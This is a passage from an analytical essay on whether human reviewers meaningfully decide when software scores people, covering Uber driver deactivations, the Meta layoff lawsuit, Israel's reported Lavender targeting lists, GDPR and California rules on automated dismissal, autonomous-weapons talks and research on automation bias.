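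According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused to give three of the four drivers information about the decisions. The fourth driver had not shown enough to succeed. The court also ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding information that would explain an algorithm's decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 it ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

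Both courts examined the same two-person check. The first accepted it because people took part, while the second wanted evidence of what they had done. The second test is better, because any company can find two employees to agree with a program.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions to block drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

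Uber disputes this and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* the company's position that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out every temporary suspension, so it doesn't show how many people lost income.

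Deactivating drivers for low ratings resembles Moor's layoff. Passengers supplied the ratings, somebody at Uber presumably decided how low was too low, and the computer compared the numbers. Calling this the computer's decision hides the people who made the rule. An automatic block is easier to defend when Uber suspects fraud, because waiting may cost passengers money and a mistaken block does limited harm if a person checks it the same day. A permanent deactivation can wait until the driver has had a chance to reply.

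### What is known about AI in layoffs

Participants in the dismissal experiments were often willing to let an AI choose, but it is much harder to find out how many managers do so. In 2025 the OECD reported on a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Managers thought the software often improved their decisions, though some worried that accountability was unclear and that they could not follow the software's logic. The survey gives only indirect evidence, because a firm can use such software without letting it choose whom to dismiss.

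A lawsuit against Meta illustrates why better evidence is scarce. According to Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026), 26 people claim that the company targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. Their central allegation is that AI tools scored the employees' productivity while they were on leave and Meta used the scores to decide whom to cut (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). Meta maintains that such decisions are "made by people" (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*).

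The judge, William Orrick, saw "serious questions" in the case but declined to stop Meta from completing the dismissals. He noted that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". They had also agreed to arbitration, as most US workers have, so they can't bring a class action or have a jury trial. Arbitration is confidential, so a worker who proves that a program discriminates may be unable to tell colleagues who have the same complaint. Reuters cites these obstacles to explain why a widely predicted wave of lawsuits over AI at work has not arrived.

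A score could do what the employees allege. Suppose two engineers each finish 20 tasks a month when working, but one is on leave for three months out of six. She finishes 60 tasks and her colleague 120, so a program that counts tasks over the whole period rates her half as productive. A manager who knows about the leave can easily correct this. If he sees only the score, he may dismiss her and believe that he made the decision himself.

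Meta's statement and the employees' allegation could therefore both be true. Moor's firm said a computer had made a choice that people had actually made. The employees accuse Meta of the reverse, saying that it attributes to people a choice that came largely from software. Either claim can be agency laundering if a company makes it to avoid explaining how it chose whom to dismiss.

### The moral buffer

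Some people who use these systems sincerely feel less responsible. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the engineer Mary Cummings attributes this to the moral buffer that an interface can put between operators and the harm they do. The buffer comes partly from distance, because an officer who redirects a missile from a thousand miles away sees symbols on a screen instead of the people it will hit. It also comes from operators starting to treat the computer as the one that made the decision and is therefore to blame.

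Cummings bases her argument about remoteness partly on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s. Milgram told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but 35% refused when the victim was in another place. She also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who found many refusals to kill in hand-to-hand fighting but virtually none among soldiers who fired from far away.

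Cummings's example of shifting the decision to a computer is APACHE, a program that estimates how ill intensive care patients are. Hospitals have used it to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, but Cummings worries that because it is usually right, an overworked doctor will start to follow it by default and tell herself that the computer turned off the life support. Danaher would count some of the doctor's relief at not having to decide as a benefit, but Cummings considers it dangerous because a doctor who no longer feels that the decision is hers has less reason to check whether the program is wrong.

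Small design features can add to the buffer. Cummings describes software for planning missile strikes in which a cheerful cartoon dog offered help. She accepts that planners are under great stress, but doesn't think a designer should relieve it by making the task more fun.

The evidence for the buffer is mostly indirect. Milgram's participants were obeying a man in the same room, not a computer. Grossman's soldiers differed in many ways besides their distance from the enemy, including how much danger they were in. Some drone crews work in safety, far from their targets, and still suffer from what they see, so distance does not always produce detachment. What the interface displays probably matters more than how far away the target is. A list of names and scores shows an officer much less than a drone's camera does.

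### Target lists in Gaza

In the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used software to produce targets faster than its analysts could alone. The army has publicly described one such system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), which recommends targets such as buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on another, Lavender, for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender rated how likely individual people in Gaza were to be militants.

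The officers said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army checked a sample, found that the system was wrong about 10% of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining why it had chosen each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups' fighters are men.

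The army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules.

Both sides agree that software helped analysts find targets, but they disagree about how much it concluded by itself and how carefully people checked it. The 20-second figure comes from a single officer's testimony and may not describe every unit or every month of the war. But the army's reply is mainly about what its rules required, while the officers were describing what they did. The army could do much to settle the matter by publishing how many of the names analysts rejected, and why.

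Reporting in 2025 revealed more about the technology than about the approvals. In March The Guardian, working with +972 and Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations so officers could ask it about people under surveillance. In April The New York Times reported that officers had used an AI-assisted audio tool in October 2023 to find the approximate location of a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari. The air strike that killed him also killed more than 125 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The tool seems to have found the right man, but its accuracy had no bearing on whether killing him justified so many other deaths. The people who ordered the strike had to make that judgment.

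### Has the person who approves decided?

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not the militants the army was looking for. An officer who checks only that the target is a man can catch a mistake only when the system has picked a woman or a child. He will approve nearly all the other mistakes, even if he does the check carefully.

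Like the physician who signs every recommendation unread, this officer decides in Moor's narrow sense but not in the broad one. He could say no and stop the attack, but he has no time to learn why the system chose this man or to look for evidence that it is wrong.

Speed alone doesn't prove that a person failed to decide. An experienced radiologist may recognise a fracture in a few seconds, and an officer who already knows a target's history may need no longer than that. The difference is that the radiologist can see the break on the X-ray for herself. It is more useful to ask whether the officer had information that could have changed his mind than how long he took.

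People made decisions, in the broad sense, earlier. According to the officers, commanders set the score that put someone on the list, and accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant. If so, there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the commanders knew roughly how often the system was wrong and decided to use it anyway. They can answer for that policy even if nobody can explain why the system listed a particular person.

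One officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He had a point, since grief can make people vengeful and careless. But he was also describing the moral buffer, which is more dangerous here than with the physician's ventilator, because an officer can decide not to attack the person named. As with drones, attacks that are easier to approve may also become more frequent.

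### The right to a human decision

Lawmakers have responded to automated dismissal mainly by requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from making significant decisions about people solely by automated means, but it allows them to do so if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law permits it or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

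In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Schufa, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. Having a bank clerk copy the score onto a form therefore does not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. Together with the Amsterdam appeal ruling, this makes it riskier for a company to hire people merely to agree with a program.

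California has passed a similar rule for work. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says that employers must also give workers notice and access to data in such cases, and that the requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. The office of the state senator who wrote the bill described it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

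Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. According to HR Dive, he objected that it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the new bill too, citing the cost of compliance and possible penalties, while the state's federation of labor unions sponsored it. Under a companion law, Senate Bill 951, employers already required to give advance notice of a mass layoff must add information about AI if automation wholly or substantially caused the layoff. These notices should eventually provide some of the missing evidence about automated jobs, though not about how employers choose whom to dismiss.

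Much will depend on the word "primarily". An employer could avoid the corroboration rule by saying that a program's score was only one of several things a manager considered. Meta's defence is broadly similar. To dispute such a claim, an employee would again need evidence from meetings she did not attend. The duty to corroborate is also weaker than a duty to reconsider. Someone looking for support for a dismissal will usually find some, because most people have missed a deadline. A reviewer who also had to record the best reason to keep the employee would find it harder to simply agree with the program.

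A legal right to a human decision can even help an organisation that wants to avoid responsibility. In the first Amsterdam ruling, the agreement of two employees was enough to defeat the drivers' claim. If the law requires only a signature, the company can keep using the program's list and blame the person who signed it. Courts have to look at what the reviewer knew and did, as the appeal court tried to, but most people who lose an account will never go to court.

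### The talks on autonomous weapons

No comparable right protects people on a target list. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its latest review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

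The United States opposed it in favour of voluntary norms, and Russia opposed it on the grounds that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. A group of experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

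*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account from a group that wants a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, under the proposed text, states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, states would only "elaborate" an instrument, and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

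Even a strong treaty might not cover a system like Lavender. The UN defines autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has intervened. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control", which could cover this case. Negotiators would then have to decide what makes control meaningful, the question that divided the two courts in Amsterdam, and they would have no power to order an army to hand over its records.

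### Does a required reviewer change the outcome?

These rules rely on a person to stop some of the machine's mistakes. In one experiment that Cummings describes, participants watched a set of gauges with the help of an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong instructions. Participants could have seen from the gauges that these instructions were wrong, but 39 out of 40 followed at least some of them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

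Real operators may have still less chance to object. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The army could say that a person was able to stop each launch, but it gave its operators only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. It also gave them confusing and often incorrect displays and, as the operators admitted, too little training.

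People can also make grave mistakes when a machine has made none. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. They thought the plane was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Investigators found no fault in the system's software or hardware. But the display did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out in their heads or on paper during a battle. A better display might have saved the passengers, but a rule that a human must decide would not have, because the crew had already made the decision themselves.

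Reviewers can do better when they know they will have to justify their decisions. In another experiment, the researchers told participants in a flight simulator that they would have to justify their strategy and results. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions, missed fewer problems and performed better overall. This supports the demand that a manager explain a dismissal to the person she dismisses, since she may check the program more carefully if she knows she will have to explain the decision.

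Some of the best evidence from real decisions comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Unlike the officer with the list, these workers had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, so they could form a view of the case without the score.

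A reviewer who changes outcomes may still make them worse. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 deactivations and is wrong about 50. If a reviewer catches 20 of these mistakes but reverses 30 sound decisions, the errors rise from 50 to 60. So counting how often people overrule a program doesn't show whether they improve its decisions. If a company's reviewer never overrules the program, the reviewer may be careless or the program may be excellent. The company could find out with a blind check of past cases, as the hospital panel could for its ventilator program, and by talking to the people affected.

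A manager who reads each file, listens to the employee and writes down her reasons will find the work slow and often painful. If her employer gives her 300 names and an afternoon, she can't do this, so the employer has decided what kind of review it will be before she starts.
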